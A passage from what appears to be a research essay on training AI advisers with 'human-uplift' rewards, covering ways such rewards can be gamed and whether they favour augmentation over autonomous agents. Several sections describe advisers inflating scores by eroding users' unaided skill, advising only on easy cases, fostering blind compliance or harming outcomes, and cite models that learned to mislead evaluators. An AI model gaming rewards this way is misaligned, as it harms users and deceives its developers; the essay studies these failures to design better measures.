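Picking the version with the best trial result also inflates the score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of an adviser, and each version's estimated accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. The best result will overstate that version's accuracy by about 3 points on average, so the developer needs another trial of the winner alone.

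### Lowering the baseline

Suppose people are right 70% of the time without an adviser and 80% with it. After a year, regular users have lost some of their skill, so their unaided accuracy is only 60%, but they still reach 80% with the adviser. If developers measure uplift by taking the adviser away from these users for a day, it has doubled:

| | At the start | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the adviser | 80% | 80% |
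| Users without it for a day | 70% | 60% |
| People who never had it | 70% | 70% |
| Uplift compared with users' own unaided accuracy | +10 | +20 |
| Uplift compared with people who never had it | +10 | +10 |

The adviser could even get worse and still appear to improve. If assisted accuracy fell to 75% and users' unaided accuracy fell to 55%, uplift would still be 20 points by the first measure but only 5 by the second.

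The measured baseline can also fall without anyone losing skill. A product might normally show a patient's test results next to the AI's advice but hide both from the comparison group. Part of the apparent benefit of the advice would then come from the test results.

A control group that has never used the adviser, but has all the usual information, prevents both errors. Developers can also leave the baseline out of the training reward. If the adviser is rewarded only for assisted accuracy, making people's unassisted decisions worse doesn't increase its reward.

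### Advising only where the gains are easy

An adviser that may stay silent can raise its average score by speaking only on the cases where its advice helps most. Suppose advice would raise people's accuracy by 30 percentage points on 20 cases and by 5 points on another 80. If the adviser speaks on all 100, people make 10 more correct decisions, an average gain of 10 points per case. If it speaks only on the first 20, people make 6 more correct decisions, but the average gain on the cases with advice is 30 points.

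An adviser could also raise its score by choosing whom to advise. In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, but by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The same AI would look much more effective if it talked only to them.

Developers can fix this by counting every eligible case, including those where the adviser said nothing, and rewarding the total improvement. If interruptions are disruptive, they can subtract a fixed amount for each piece of advice, as TeamRules does for disagreements. A total can still undervalue difficult cases that matter a lot, since correcting a serious misdiagnosis counts the same as correcting a trivial error. Developers can weight cases differently, but someone has to choose the weights.

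### Dependence in repeat users

Even without a baseline in the reward, an adviser can gain from people's dependence on it. In an earlier example, people who followed a 90%-accurate adviser 40% of the time were right in 78% of cases. If they stop thinking and follow it every time, they are right in 90%. The reward rises by 12 percentage points, and any loss of skill stays hidden as long as they have the adviser. The Turkish mathematics trial described earlier shows that better assisted scores can come with worse scores on a later test.

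The delayed tests described earlier, which people take without the adviser, can detect this, and the 2026 persuasion experiments show how much a delay can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments measured opinions on policy rather than skills, but someone who learned a fact from an adviser may forget it just as quickly.

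Testing people without the AI can show that they have lost a skill, but not whether the loss matters. A hospital might accept the loss if software always performs the task, but not if doctors must still do it when the system fails.

### Advice that changes the outcome

Suppose a school asks an adviser to help its teachers predict which pupils will pass an exam, and scores the teachers' predictions against the results. One pupil has a 60% chance of passing. If the adviser says the pupil will pass and the teacher agrees, the prediction has a 60% chance of being right. If the adviser says the pupil will fail, the school may cancel the pupil's extra lessons, and the chance of passing may drop to 20%. The prediction of failure then has an 80% chance of being right, so the adviser can expect a higher score because its advice harmed the pupil.

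Useful advice can also lower an adviser's accuracy score. If a warning leads the school to give the pupil more help and the pupil passes, the prediction of failure counts as an error.

This can't happen in the text-detection task, because the author of a post is fixed before anyone reads the hints. Liang and colleagues prevent it in their simulation by letting the chatbot affect the outcome only through what the customer chooses. A better reward for the school's adviser would depend on how many pupils pass rather than on whether its predictions come true. Researchers would assign some schools to use the adviser and others not to, then compare their pass rates. This requires far more pupils than checking individual predictions does. An adviser could also still raise the pass rate in undesirable ways, such as persuading weaker pupils not to take the exam.

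### What the remedies leave open

| Remedy | Failures it can catch or reduce | Failures it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control group that never used the adviser | Lowered baseline; easy gains, if every case counts; harm to outcomes, if researchers measure them directly | Steering; wrong labels; lost skill that the adviser conceals |
| Deliberately wrong advice | Steering | Wrong labels; easy gains; dependence that develops later; changed outcomes |
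| Unaided follow-up tests | Dependence; lowered baseline, if there is also a control group | Steering while people have the adviser; wrong labels; easy gains; changed outcomes |
| Fresh human trials | Text that moves only the reader model | Steering; wrong labels; dependence, if the trial is short; easy gains; changed outcomes |
| Limits on the form of advice | Some steering; some text that moves only the reader model | Wrong labels; easy gains; dependence; changed outcomes |

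None of the five tests detects wrong labels, because every test that grades decisions uses labels too. A developer who ran all five with the same flawed labels would only confirm that the adviser leads people to the raters' answers.

Some of the remedies will also become harder to use as more people rely on AI at work, because it will be difficult to find a control group that has never used an adviser. Even people who avoid AI may learn from colleagues or textbooks that depend on it. If the control group declines along with everyone else, comparing the two groups would hide the decline.

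Tests with wrong advice have a different problem. If people know some advice is false, they will probably be more suspicious than usual, so the test will underestimate how readily they follow errors. If they don't know, the researchers are deceiving them. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical problems, excluded people who might be vulnerable, and told everyone the truth afterwards. A hospital could do the same with old or invented cases, but it couldn't ethically give doctors false advice about current patients.

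Limits on form, such as message length, apply to every piece of advice, not just to those in a test, but they can also remove useful information. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues made one AI write messages at the same speed as the debaters and of about the same length. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it became no more persuasive than coached debaters. But the limit did not make the AI more honest, and people's ratings of how much they had learned were about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale.

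A strict format isn't enough either. Li and Yin could change only the numbers attached to each feature, and that still influenced people. Requiring the numbers to come from the AI model's actual calculations would have blocked their method. No equally simple rule exists for free text, because a true sentence can mislead by what it leaves out.

Automatic checks would be cheaper than trials, but they aren't yet a good substitute. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score 13,000 conversations for 15 kinds of manipulation, but all the users were simulated, and both they and the judge were versions of GPT-4o. Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading programs from a model's internal activations. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the model that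 had learned to mislead evaluators through ordinary training.

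## Does this reward favour augmentation over autonomous agents?

Most training signals for good judgment score the AI's own output. A forecasting score compares the AI's probability with what happened, an expert grades its report using a rubric, or an AI judge picks the better of two answers. If training on one of these signals improves the AI's judgment, the improvement helps an agent that acts alone as much as it helps a person who asks the AI for advice. A human-uplift reward instead measures how much the AI improves a person's decisions, so the AI gets no reward for an insight that people can't follow or don't believe.

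The human-uplift reward may be the only training signal that favours tools for human judgment over agents that act alone. This possibility matters to people who support differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

To test whether a human-uplift reward favours augmentation, researchers would need to measure how much each reward raises both standalone and assisted accuracy. Suppose training on a verifiable reward raises standalone accuracy by 10 points and assisted accuracy by 3, while the same amount of training on a human-uplift reward raises standalone accuracy by 4 and assisted accuracy by 9. The human-uplift reward then favours augmentation. If it instead raised standalone accuracy by 12 and assisted accuracy by 9, it would be better than the verifiable reward for both people and autonomous agents. Researchers who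 measured only assisted accuracy could not distinguish these cases, because the gain is 9 points in both.

### Who has argued for it

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made a related argument, about economic incentives rather than model training, in his 2022 essay on the "Turing Trap", which *Income Inequality, Cause and Cure* (2022) quotes at length. He argues that workers lose bargaining power as machines become better substitutes for their labour, whereas workers whom AI augments can still insist on a share of the value. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

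Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, bring it closer to training by proposing "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They argue that such tests would turn machine learning towards augmentation. On the project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, they describe a team's performance as

Y = f(K, L),

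where K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The AI alone scores f(K, 0) and the person alone scores f(0, L). The slope of f with respect to L is the value of another minute of human time.

That slope matters because a team's score can rise while the person becomes irrelevant. Suppose this year's AI solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and 75 with a person, and next year's solves 80 either way. The team has improved by five tasks, but human time, which used to add 15 tasks, now adds none. The team's score alone would not show this change, but Haupt and Brynjolfsson do recommend reporting the slope and all three scores.

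Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that benchmarks steer AI development, and that current ones steer it towards replacing people. They expect team evaluations to encourage skills such as asking good questions, expressing uncertainty and helping people learn. They would keep standalone tests, which they consider essential for uses such as driverless cars. They propose a way to evaluate systems rather than a reward, but they expect that good team benchmarks would lead developers to look for training methods that improve team performance. They reply to objections about cost, noise and subjectivity, but don't discuss what happens if the AI improves until the person has nothing to add.

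None of these works claims that human uplift is the only signal with this effect, and nobody seems to have defended that claim in print. It is still worth testing, because the reasons it might fail also apply to weaker versions.

An agent can work autonomously and still augment human decisions, which complicates the question. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes increasingly autonomous agents that could help people manage their attention, notice their own biases and spot deception in political debate. An agent might spend three hours reading court records and then write a one-page brief for a judge. It works almost entirely alone, but the judge still makes the decision. A human-uplift reward would encourage this agent to get better at research, a skill that an agent making the decision itself could also use.

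### When people have little to add

Suppose an adviser is right in 98 of 100 cases and people alone are right in 70. In 29 cases only the adviser is right, and in one case only the person is. If people follow right advice half the time and wrong advice a fifth of the time, the disagreement formula gives an uplift of 14.3 percentage points. If they follow all the advice, the uplift is 28 points, and if they also learn to reject it in the one case where only they are right, it is 29. So 13.7 of the 14.7 points still available come from getting people to follow all the advice.

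With the 85%-accurate adviser from the earlier example, by contrast, people gained 17 points by using some judgment about its advice and would have gained only 15 by always following it. The reward therefore discourages blind compliance when people can catch many of the AI's errors, but encourages it when they can catch very few. In that case the adviser would do just as well without the person, and an employer could save money by letting it decide.

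People can come to defer to an AI even when nobody has trained it to encourage this. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), groups of people answered questions from several AI safety tests, with or without a language model's help. Their overall accuracy was 62.5% without help, and 61.7% and 64.5% with two forms of help. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy fell from about 36% to about 21% with either form, while on questions it got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. In one test, people recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% and 84.9% with it. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain all of these differences.

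If all these figures cover the same questions, the models were right about 65% of the time, little better than the people they were helping, which is why the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same changes in behaviour would have raised overall accuracy by about 6 to 10 points. A human-uplift reward would have counted this as a success, even though people would have caught far fewer errors.

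One argument for keeping a person involved is that people often know things the AI doesn't. A doctor has spoken to the patient, while the AI has only the records. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and in eight of the other ten the doctor has information that would give the right answer. A doctor who always followed the AI would get those eight wrong, and good advice would help the doctor see when to overrule it. This gives the person a lasting role only if the information is hard to pass on to the AI. Otherwise the doctor could type it into the system and let the AI decide. A human-uplift reward can't show which arrangement is better, because it only measures decisions the person makes.

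*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) supports keeping people involved in fact-checking, but the benefit came from dividing the work between people and the AI, not from advising people on their share. People's unaided accuracy rose with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%. A procedure that used the AI's confidence to combine its judgments with people's did better than either alone, and reached 90.3% when it took the majority vote of several people. On the cases left to people, showing them evidence no longer had a detectable benefit, and also showing them the AI's judgments and confidence made them less accurate.

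Another reply is that people must be able to catch an AI's rare errors because some could be disastrous. The reward can account for this by giving such cases more weight. Suppose the one case where only the person is right matters as much as 50 ordinary ones. With the 98%-accurate adviser, complying every time then gains 29 and loses 50, for a net loss of 21. People who follow right advice half the time and wrong advice a fifth of the time have a net gain of 4.5, so the weighted reward no longer favours blind compliance.

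But such cases are rare by assumption, so the reward for handling them well would be very noisy. Developers also need to know the correct answer to compute the reward, and oversight matters most where nobody is sure of that answer. Invented cases with known errors could supply some of this training if those errors are similar enough to real ones.

### Rewarding what people can do alone

Of the versions of the human-uplift reward, a reward for retained understanding has the best claim to favour augmentation. It avoids the problem of compliance because people take the test without an adviser. It would also lose its purpose if the AI made all the decisions and nobody learned anything.

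The Turkish mathematics trial showed that the two versions can conflict, and a newer experiment suggests the same. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. Those who had an AI's help finished with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for those who played without it. When both groups then played without help, the advantage shrank, though people who had used the AI still rated their own success higher. Among those people, the ones who scored higher with the AI tended to score lower without it (a correlation of −0.31). Weaker players may have relied on the AI more, so this doesn't prove that its help harmed anyone.

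There is also some evidence that teaching is a separate skill from solving problems. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with fact-checking, cites an earlier evaluation in which even the best language model got less than half of the available points for encouraging people to learn. More capable models did no better than weaker ones. If that is generally true, ordinary training won't produce good teachers, and developers will have to reward teaching directly.

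An AI tutor still has to know its subject. If a model learns more chemistry in order to teach it, an agent built from the same model would know more chemistry too. Rewarding the understanding a person retains makes that person necessary for measuring success, but it doesn't prevent the AI from becoming more capable of working alone.

### Putting a price on the person's time

The usual human-uplift reward treats people's time as free. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, include its cost. For each case, their system decides whether to consult a person at all. If it doesn't, the AI's answer stands. If it does, it also chooses what to show the person, such as the AI's confidence or a warning, and how to combine the two answers. The loss on a case is

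(loss from the AI's answer), if it doesn't consult anyone, or

(loss from the combined answer) + c, if it does,

where c is the cost of asking. Consulting someone is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than c.

Suppose the AI alone is wrong in 5% of cases and the AI and a person together are wrong in 3%. Each error counts as a loss of 1, and each consultation adds a loss of 0.01. Consulting a person has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, which is better than 0.05 for the AI alone. Now suppose a new model is wrong in 2.5% of cases alone and 2% with a person. Consulting a person now has an expected loss of 0.03, which is worse than 0.025, so the system should switch to full automation even though the team has improved too.

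The human-uplift reward for an adviser that always speaks is a special case of this. The system must consult a person every time, the person's answer is final, and c is zero, so the system chooses only what to show. The reward is appealing because it directs all the training towards helping the person. But it does this by taking the person's presence as given, so its main limitation is that it gives no reason to keep the person there.

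Gao and colleagues call people "impressionable" because their answers depend on how the system presents the AI's output. Their method learns from records of past interactions how each way of presenting the output affects the final answer. It can then produce a new policy without retraining when a penalty changes. On a busy night, for example, a hospital could raise the penalty for using a specialist's time, and the system would leave more cases to the AI. In tests based on classification, radiology and house prices, the policies did about as well as the alternatives or better.

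HD-RL's reward also relies mainly on a model that predicts how people respond to advice. Developers can therefore use the same kind of model to improve advice or to work out when to stop asking people.

### Advice for another AI

The recipient of advice doesn't have to be a person. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trained a small language model to advise an AI agent whose own parameters stay fixed. The method has several steps:

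1. Run the agent on training questions with known answers, and have a strong model describe what went wrong each time it fails. Group the descriptions into a short list of strategies and a longer list of specific fixes.
2. Run the agent on every question with every strategy, and record which one gives the best answer. If none beats the agent's usual approach, the best advice is to change nothing.
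3. Have a teacher that can see all the results choose the strategy, fixes and other details that would have helped most.
4. Train the adviser to write that advice from the question alone.

Koyluoglu uses imitation of a teacher rather than reinforcement learning, but measures success by the agent's average score with advice minus its average score without it, on the same questions. This is uplift with a machine in place of the person. The paper also describes earlier work that used reinforcement learning to train advisers on the results of the model they advised.

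The main test used a financial research agent made by Samaya, the company where Koyluoglu works. On 220 questions written by experts, advice raised the agent's score from 52.9% to 56.6%. The agent's high-effort setting scored 56.0%, and the advised agent cost 37% less per question. In a simulated online shop, advice raised a much smaller agent's success rate from 3.8% to 23.2%, partly by telling it exactly which size and colour buttons to click.

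An adviser and an AI agent together make a more capable autonomous system, so rewarding advice doesn't in itself favour people. ComplLLM's findings also improved a language model's decisions, a use Guo and colleagues designed the framework to allow. In their framework, the recipient of the advice can also be the source of the original recommendation, so an AI could make a decision and then use ComplLLM to look for evidence it had overlooked.

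Advising seems to be a different skill from doing the work, even when the recipient is an AI. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven work tasks. Each model did the tasks itself and also wrote guidance for a weaker model doing them. The two resulting rankings were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the model that did the task best was not the best assistant. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no guidance than with guidance from any model. AI judges chose the better outputs and no person received the guidance, so the study can't show which model would help people most. It does suggest that a reward for advice develops a skill that standalone scores miss, but autonomous systems could use that skill too.

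The best argument that this reward favours augmentation is that people and AI agents need different advice. An AI agent might need help finding the button for a clothing size, but few shoppers would. When Shu and colleagues trained one adviser on a language model's decisions and another on people's, the one trained on people's decisions helped people considerably more. Basing the reward on human decisions therefore makes the advice suit people better. It is unknown whether this also makes the advice less useful to AI agents, because Shu and colleagues don't report how a language model would do with HD-RL's hints.

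### Skills that carry over

HD-RL's adviser can increase its reward by getting better at recognising AI-written text. An agent that removed AI-written posts without asking anyone could use the same ability.

Band and colleagues' forecast reward made their model better at expressing doubt without making it less accurate, which is consistent with this worry. An agent could also use that skill to decide when to act and when to gather more information.

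An adviser may also learn how people think, which could help an agent that negotiates with them or tries to manipulate them. It is less clear whether this would help the agent with other tasks. *S1CogBench* (2026) tests how well models perform in psychology experiments and how well they predict people's choices in them. It scores predictions by the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each choice, so lower is better.

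In one experiment, a model called Nox was the most accurate open model when it acted for itself (32.1%), but its predictions of human choices scored 1.552, worse than the 1.386 for treating every option as equally likely (lower scores are better). Another model, Minitaur, predicted people best, at 1.344. In a different experiment, Nox was the best open model at both acting for itself and predicting people. The ranking also depended on how the researchers turned a model's probabilities into actions. When they always took the most likely option in the first experiment, Minitaur was also the most accurate.

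So some models that predict people well also perform well, but others don't. The comparison is between existing models, so it doesn't show how training a model to predict people better would affect its performance.

Developers can limit how much training an AI to help people also improves its standalone performance by restricting what the training changes. In Noti and Chen's bail experiment and Buçinca and colleagues' exercise study, training affected only when and how people saw the AI's output, so the AI's standalone accuracy could not change. These are the clearest examples so far of training that helps people without making the underlying AI more accurate. But the restriction kept the AI's accuracy fixed, and it would also protect against standalone gains with many other rewards.

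### Training an agent on the improved decisions

An adviser that improves human decisions could also produce the data needed to train an agent that replaces its users. Suppose people with an adviser are right 87% of the time, more often than the people or the adviser would be alone. Developers could record these decisions and train an agent to imitate them. If three people judged each case and made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 95% of the time, and an agent trained on these verdicts might become more accurate than any one of them. In practice, people who read the same advice tend to make the same mistakes, so the majority would be right less than 95% of the time.

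The human decisions collected during training add very little to a developer's ability to build an autonomous agent, because a human-uplift reward already requires the correct answer to every case. Developers can train an agent on those answers directly, and have no reason to use human decisions that are right 87% or 95% of the time. The risk is more serious later, when people use the adviser on cases whose answers nobody has recorded. Their decisions could then be the best labels available for training an agent.

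An agent could not easily copy decisions that depended on knowledge the person never wrote down. A company could also promise not to train agents on its customers' decisions. That promise might work, but it would be a rule about data use, which a company could adopt however it had trained its adviser.

The need for correct answers also limits what choosing this reward could achieve. Almost anywhere a developer can compute a human-uplift reward, a competitor can compute a verifiable reward from the same answers, at much lower cost and without recruiting anyone. Choosing the human-uplift reward would therefore change what one developer's system is good at without making autonomous agents harder for others to build. Rewards based on the outcomes of people's actions are a partial exception, because some outcomes happen only if a person acts.

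### Other rewards that involve a person

Several other training methods involve or simulate people, so they are relevant to the claim that human uplift is the only signal of its kind.

In learning to defer, an AI answers some cases and leaves others to a person, and training scores the final answer, whoever gives it. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Developers usually reward the winner, but they could reward both systems for the accuracy of the judge's decision. They could also give this reward to a single AI that criticises an answer. Training for checkable answers rewards correct solutions that a weaker checker, usually another model, can verify. CollabLLM, a method for training chatbots, rewards a reply by how well the rest of the conversation with a simulated user is likely to go. An empowerment objective rewards an assistant for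 increasing a person's influence over what happens next, without needing to know what the person wants.

| Signal | What earns reward | Does training need a person? | Does the result also work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward or forecast score | The AI's own answer | No | Yes |
| Expert rubric or AI feedback | The quality of the AI's output | Only to write a rubric, if there is one | Yes |
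| Human uplift | A person's decision after advice | Yes, or a model of people's decisions | Probably in part; nobody has measured how much |
| Retained understanding | A person's later decisions without advice | Yes, or a model of how people learn | Only the knowledge behind the teaching |
| Learning to defer | The final answer, from the AI or the person | Yes, or records of people's answers | Yes, on the cases it keeps |
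| Debate or critique scored by the judge's accuracy | The judge's decision | No, the judge can be an AI | Usually, since a model that can argue about an answer can also give one |
| Checkable answers | A correct answer that a weaker checker accepts | No | Yes |
| CollabLLM | The expected result of a whole conversation | No, it simulates the user | In part, since the AI writes much of the result |
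| Empowerment | The person's influence over what happens next | Yes, or a model of one | No, there would be nobody to empower |

The table counts against the exclusive claim. An empowerment objective depends on a person at least as much as a human-uplift reward does, because it has no meaning without one. It also gives the AI a reason to leave choices open, whereas an adviser with a human-uplift reward can gain by steering someone firmly to the right answer. However, an empowerment objective doesn't reward good decisions. Someone with a great deal of influence over a company could use it to ruin the company.

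Debate is another reason to doubt that this reward favours augmentation. If the judge is a person and the reward is the accuracy of the judge's decision, debate is a form of human-uplift reward in which the advice comes from two sides. But the judge can also be a language model, in which case the same method trains a system that involves no people. Whether a method favours augmentation therefore depends less on its name than on who or what receives the output during training, and on whether that recipient resembles the people who will use the system.

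Learning to defer works best where people and the AI make different mistakes, but its score doesn't depend on keeping people involved. As the AI improves, it defers less, which is an advantage for someone who wants the most accurate decisions at the lowest cost.

### The missing experiment

Researchers could test the comparative claim by training copies of one model with the two rewards, then measuring both copies with and without people. The HD-RL trial comes closest, because all its advisers started from the same model and Shu and colleagues describe a common set of training settings. But they report only part of what a comparison needs:

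| Model | People's accuracy with its hints | Its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trained on its own verdict | 54.6% | 85.7% |
| Trained on predicted human decisions (HD-RL) | 63.7% | Not reported |

The only evidence of the untrained model's ability is Qwen's 76.4% accuracy when it played a participant, but it had hints from other models and judged different posts. If HD-RL's own accuracy is also about 76%, its reward made the model a better adviser but no better as an agent, which would strongly support the claim that the reward favours augmentation on this task. If it is about 86%, the reward improved the model as an agent as much as the verifiable reward did, and helped people more. If it is higher still, learning to explain the evidence to people may have made the model better at finding it.

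Shu and colleagues say they are releasing the trained model and their data, so other researchers could fill this gap without recruiting participants, by asking the model for its verdict on the 678 posts from the trial. That is enough posts to estimate its accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The verifiable-reward model was trained to state a verdict and HD-RL's model wasn't, so both might need the same short training in how to state one. Otherwise, the comparison would partly measure practice with the format.

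A few earlier studies measured both sides in some form. In an artificial example from Bansal and colleagues, the classifier became less accurate as the team improved, which matches the claim. But a formula stood in for the person, and on the study's real datasets the team's actual payoff fell. Band and colleagues compared two rewards on one language model, but their readers interpreted paragraphs and didn't make their own decisions. Wongchamcharoen and colleagues compared doing a task with advising on it, but they tested existing models and didn't vary how developers had trained them.

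A full experiment would randomly assign new people to see no advice, advice from the untrained model, or advice from one of the two trained copies. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 2,900 decisions in each of these four groups, as worked out earlier, or about 11,600 in total, one and a half times as many as in the HD-RL trial. Giving the same advice to a language model would show how much of the benefit carries over to a machine reader, and testing people a few weeks later would show what they had learned.

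"Equal compute" also needs defining, as either the same number of training updates or the same total budget. For the same number of updates, HD-RL's reward takes more resources, because a large model has to process every set of hints to score it and developers first have to collect human decisions. With the same total budget, developers could do much more training with the verifiable reward. Matching updates is better for studying what a model learns from each reward, while matching budgets is more useful to a developer choosing between them.

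Kulveit and colleagues propose a study that could provide the measurements on a more realistic task. Programmers would fix real problems from open-source software, and the study would compare people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI either live or in turns. Participants would also attempt other problems without help before and after the main task. The proposed study would evaluate existing systems, but researchers could also use it on two copies of one model trained with different rewards. They could then compare the gains in what the AI does alone, what people do with it, and what people can do on their own afterwards.

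Whether the reward favours augmentation could depend on the task. People are close to chance at spotting AI-written text and the AI is much better, so most of the possible improvement comes from getting them to agree with the AI. The reward is more likely to favour augmentation where people know things the AI doesn't. Testing both kinds of task would show whether any advantage for augmentation depends on that knowledge.
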